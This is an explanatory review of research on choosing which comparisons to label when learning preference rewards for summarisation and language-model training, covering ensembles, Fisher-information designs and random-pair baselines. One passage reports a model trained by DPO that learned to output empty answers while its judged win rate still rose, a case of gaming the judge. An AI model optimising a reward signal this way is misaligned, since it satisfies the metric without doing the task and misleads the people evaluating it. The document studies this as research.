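*APRIL: Interactively Learning to Summarise* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) describes a method for summarizing a set of news articles by picking sentences from them, guided by a user's comparisons. The method shares its name with the 2012 robot-learning algorithm but works differently. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least hundreds of thousands of answers on other language tasks, even when every answer was correct.

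The new method learns a ranking of possible summaries from comparisons, then searches for the best summary without collecting more comparisons. The ranking combines a weighted sum of 200 features with an existing formula for scoring summaries. For the comparisons, the method selects the summaries whose estimated chance of being the best is closest to 50%.

A program answered the questions, preferring the summary that shared more wording with summaries written by people. The table shows the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the learned ranking of 10,000 summaries and the true ranking. The formula alone scored 0.206.

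| Simulated user | Questions | Random questions | Uncertain summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0.211 | 0.253 |
| Never makes a mistake | 100 | 0.258 | 0.418 |
| Picks at random 30% of the time | 100 | 0.212 | 0.330 |
| Often errs on close pairs | 100 | 0.210 | 0.225 |

Choosing the questions helped a lot until the simulated user became very unreliable. The user in the last row picks the better of two summaries only 62% of the time when their values differ by 0.5, on a scale where the best possible summary scores about 3. Jamieson and Nowak's method for handling contradictory answers did about as well as asking random questions.

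Seven people then compared summaries from the new method and an earlier one on three topics, and all of them preferred the new method's summaries every time. But a program had answered the questions used to produce those summaries, and the two methods differed in more than their choice of questions. In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) then tested the method with real users. They report that people could easily give reliable preferences between summaries, and that the method again beat the earlier one.

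### When all the networks start as copies

Gao's learner fitted a small set of weights from scratch, whereas Gleave and Irving tested active choice on a reward model made from a pretrained language model with 417 million weights. They had about 93,000 comparisons of summaries that people had already judged, and let the learner see the judgments for 4,096 of them. It chose each of these from 16 comparisons drawn at random.

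Researchers tried three ways of choosing which comparisons to label. One chose the comparison whose answer was hardest to predict. Another chose the comparison on which an ensemble of networks disagreed most, a method that had given mixed results in control tasks. The third picked a network from the ensemble at random and chose the comparison for which that network predicted the highest reward. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

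The first method unsurprisingly failed, because it favours comparisons on which people disagree. Ensemble disagreement is supposed to exclude this kind of uncertainty.

To find out why disagreement failed too, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on some of the comparisons, with answers drawn from that model, so they could measure the error on every comparison. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three networks and at most 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average prediction was still well calibrated. When it gave an answer a 70% chance of being right, for example, that answer was right about 70% of the time. The average prediction was therefore a good estimate of how often the ensemble would be wrong, but disagreement was a poor guide to which errors more answers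 would fix.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too similar. They all started as copies of one pretrained model and differed only in their random last layers and in which half of the answers they learned from. Pretraining reduces the number of answers a network needs because the network can stay close to a good starting point, but networks that stay close to the same starting point also stay close to each other.

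The result covers only one task and a fixed set of comparisons. Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than the recorded ones, and that an ensemble of thousands of networks might estimate uncertainty well enough.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, avoided ensembles by estimating uncertainty only in the last layer of a single network, which has about 512 weights. They used the Laplace approximation, as Chu and Ghahramani had done for Gaussian processes. After 1,400 comparisons judged by another model, the learner predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. This gain is small for a test with 500 questions, where chance can easily shift a result by two percentage points. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures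 were 63.5% and 54.9%, but they came from a single run, and the 63.5% was the best of five settings. The language model had 70 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### Designing questions with Fisher information

If the features stay fixed, the learner can calculate how much a comparison would narrow down the weights. Statisticians call this quantity *Fisher information*. Let z be the difference between the features of two answers, and p the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the first. The total information from a set of questions is then

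$$H = \sum p(1 - p)\, z z^{\top}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the person is equally likely to pick either answer, and falls to about 0.05 when p is 95%. The matrix zzᵀ records which combination of weights the question tests. If the two answers are identical, z is zero and comparing them provides no information.

The variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair is roughly zᵀH⁻¹z. Suppose there is only one feature and the learner has asked 100 questions, each with z = 1 and p = 50%. Then H is 25, so the variance is 1/25 and the standard error is 0.2.

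Statisticians have two standard ways of choosing questions with this matrix. A *D-optimal* design maximizes the determinant of H, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A *G-optimal* design minimizes the variance of the prediction for the most uncertain pair.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both designs waste questions when the goal is to predict which answer in each pair people prefer. A learner may be very unsure how much better one answer is and still be sure that it is better. Their simpler method therefore subtracts the size of the estimated difference from its margin of error, and asks about the pair with the highest result:

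| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | ±2 | −1 |
| B | 0.1 | ±0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | ±1 | 0.8 |

A learner that selects the pair with the least certain estimate picks pair A, although the first answer is almost certainly better. One that selects the pair whose answers it rates most nearly equal picks pair B, where its estimate is already fairly precise. Zhao and Jun's method picks pair C.

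Zhao and Jun show how much their method can reduce the number of answers needed, using an example of d pairs that have no features in common. The reward difference is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small number ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs d/ε² answers and theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 answers against 1,100. The G-optimal method keeps collecting answers on every pair until the hardest one is settled, while Zhao and Jun's stops collecting them on the easy pairs early.

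Their second, more complicated method comes with a guarantee for any set of pairs. The main term in the number of answers it needs is proportional, up to logarithms, to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{z^{\top} H_{\lambda}^{-1} z}{(z^{\top}\theta)^2}$$

where θ lists the true weights, λ is the share of questions given to each pair, and H_λ is the average information per question under those shares. The bound is large if some pair has a small reward difference and the other questions provide little information about it. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case, so they were no better for easy sets of pairs than for hard ones. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can improve on ρ* by more than a constant factor, which grows with the largest reward difference in the set.

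The guarantee assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features, that people answer according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that the two answers in a pair are never exactly equal. It also assumes that asking the same question again gives an independent answer, which is more plausible with many judges than with one. The method has to repeat all its main questions at the end, because the formula for the margin of error doesn't hold when earlier answers have influenced the choice of questions.

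The goal may also be too strict for training a language model. Under it, a mistake about two nearly equal answers counts as much as a mistake about a helpful answer and a dangerous one. Near-ties take the most comparisons to settle, although getting them wrong does the least harm. A learner that chose questions by regret would ignore many of them.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on recorded human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using fixed features from a small Gemma model. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than choosing questions at random and than four other active methods. The D-optimal method did well early but then improved little, while the method of asking about the closest calls started slowly and caught up later. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and had two larger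 reward models score the picks. Their method's picks received higher average scores than those of every alternative, although some differences were within the margin of error.

### Learning while the model changes

Zhao and Jun's learner chose from existing answers, but in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had the language model write new answers as it learned. They used a 9-billion-weight Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and maths.

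A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro took the place of people. It had learned from real human choices, and turned its scores into simulated choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | When the models learn | Which pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the answers are in | Two random answers from the original model |
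| Periodic | After every 25,600 comparisons, starting again each time | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 comparisons | Two random answers out of 16 from the latest model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 comparisons | The two answers out of 16 on which an ensemble disagrees most |

The score for each method was how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed method did as well after fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the offline method did after 200,000.

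This tenfold saving comes from comparing the last row of the table with the first, so it combines the effect of continual updating with the effect of choosing pairs. The online method is the right baseline for measuring the second effect, since it also learns continually but picks its pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues plot results for all four methods and conclude that continual updating and uncertainty-guided choice each bring enormous gains, but they give a number only for the combined saving.

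Continual updating has two advantages. As in the robot experiments, the questions reflect the model's current behavior. The reward model can also score answers that the judge never sees. After each batch of comparisons, the language model trains on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's scores.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. If the reward model estimates that an answer has a 60% chance of beating another, the two answers normally get signals of +0.1 and −0.1. With an addition of 0.02, for example, they get +0.12 and −0.08. The offline baseline doesn't use this adjustment.

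Their ensemble may also avoid the problem that Gleave and Irving found. It has 100 small networks that share the same main model, rather than a few complete networks. Each small network adds the outputs of two parts, one that learns from the answers and one with random weights that never change. Where there is plenty of data, the first part learns to compensate for the random part, so the small networks agree. Where there is little data, the random parts still make their predictions differ. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of weights.

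In one example, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The ensemble disagrees least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral.". The learner would therefore select the second pair for judgment. It doesn't choose the prompts; the researchers leave that for future work.

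Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion offline, a thousandfold reduction. This projection comes from fitting curves to their results and extending them. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, each used for one comparison, so the offline curve has to extend to about 5,000 times as much data. A small error in its slope could greatly change the projected reduction.

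### Random pairs as a strong baseline

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared chosen pairs directly with random ones. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer y to a prompt x has the implied reward

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

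where π is the probability that the current model writes the answer, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. An answer gets a higher reward if training has made it more likely.

In both versions, the current model kept writing new answers for comparison. The active version first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. The researchers trained four language models with up to about 7 billion weights, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. They ran each combination three times and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The table shows some of the results.

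| Goal | Judge | Language model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 | 0.720 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.623 | 0.643 |
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 |

Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already have most of the knowledge they need, and that random answers from the current model vary enough for training to supply the rest.

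A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one case, Gemma-2B gradually stopped writing anything as it learned from the Beaver judge. By step 500, all 16 answers checked were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 0.70. The researchers therefore also tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks. With this model and judge, average accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points when pairs were picked at random and hardly changed when they were actively chosen.

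Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing pairs actively can stabilize training when a model is prone to collapse. The evidence is weak, because the results for random pairs varied so much that a single collapse in three runs would explain the drop. The opposite happened when Llama-3.2-3B was trained with the small reward model to follow instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points with actively chosen pairs and rose slightly with random ones.

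Choosing the pairs took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. This is a serious drawback when a program supplies the answers. But if people needed five minutes for each comparison, the extra computing would add about three minutes per cycle, which is less than the time needed for one answer.

### Why both results can be right

For their headline figure, Asghari and colleagues compared a complete new method with offline training, whereas both of Oh and colleagues' versions learned online. Online learning could produce a large saving even if choosing the pairs added little or nothing to it.

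Asghari and colleagues report a further gain from choosing pairs, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent one. The selection rules may explain this. Asghari and colleagues select pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. Oh and colleagues select pairs with a large difference in implied reward, where the model already strongly predicts which answer will win. If the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, and its estimate is right, the judge's choice provides at most 0.29 bits of information on average. Such a question is useful mainly when the model is confidently wrong. Zhao and Jun's method would usually skip these pairs.

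The training methods differ too. Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model, which let them measure uncertainty, and they report that the methods they tried without one were not competitive. Oh and colleagues used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so their negative result may not apply to learners that have one.

Model size is a less convincing explanation, since 7 billion and 9 billion weights are close. If strong pretraining were enough to make active choice useless, it should have done so in the larger model too. The judges could matter more. Asghari and colleagues used a single judge, whose choices followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that their reward model assumed. Oh and colleagues found that results varied a lot between judges. Asghari and colleagues also measured success only by their judge's preferences, so their results don't show whether general ability suffered.

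Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and say that others might do better. The most useful next experiment would compare pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement with random pairs using several judges, including people, because neither study collected new answers from people.
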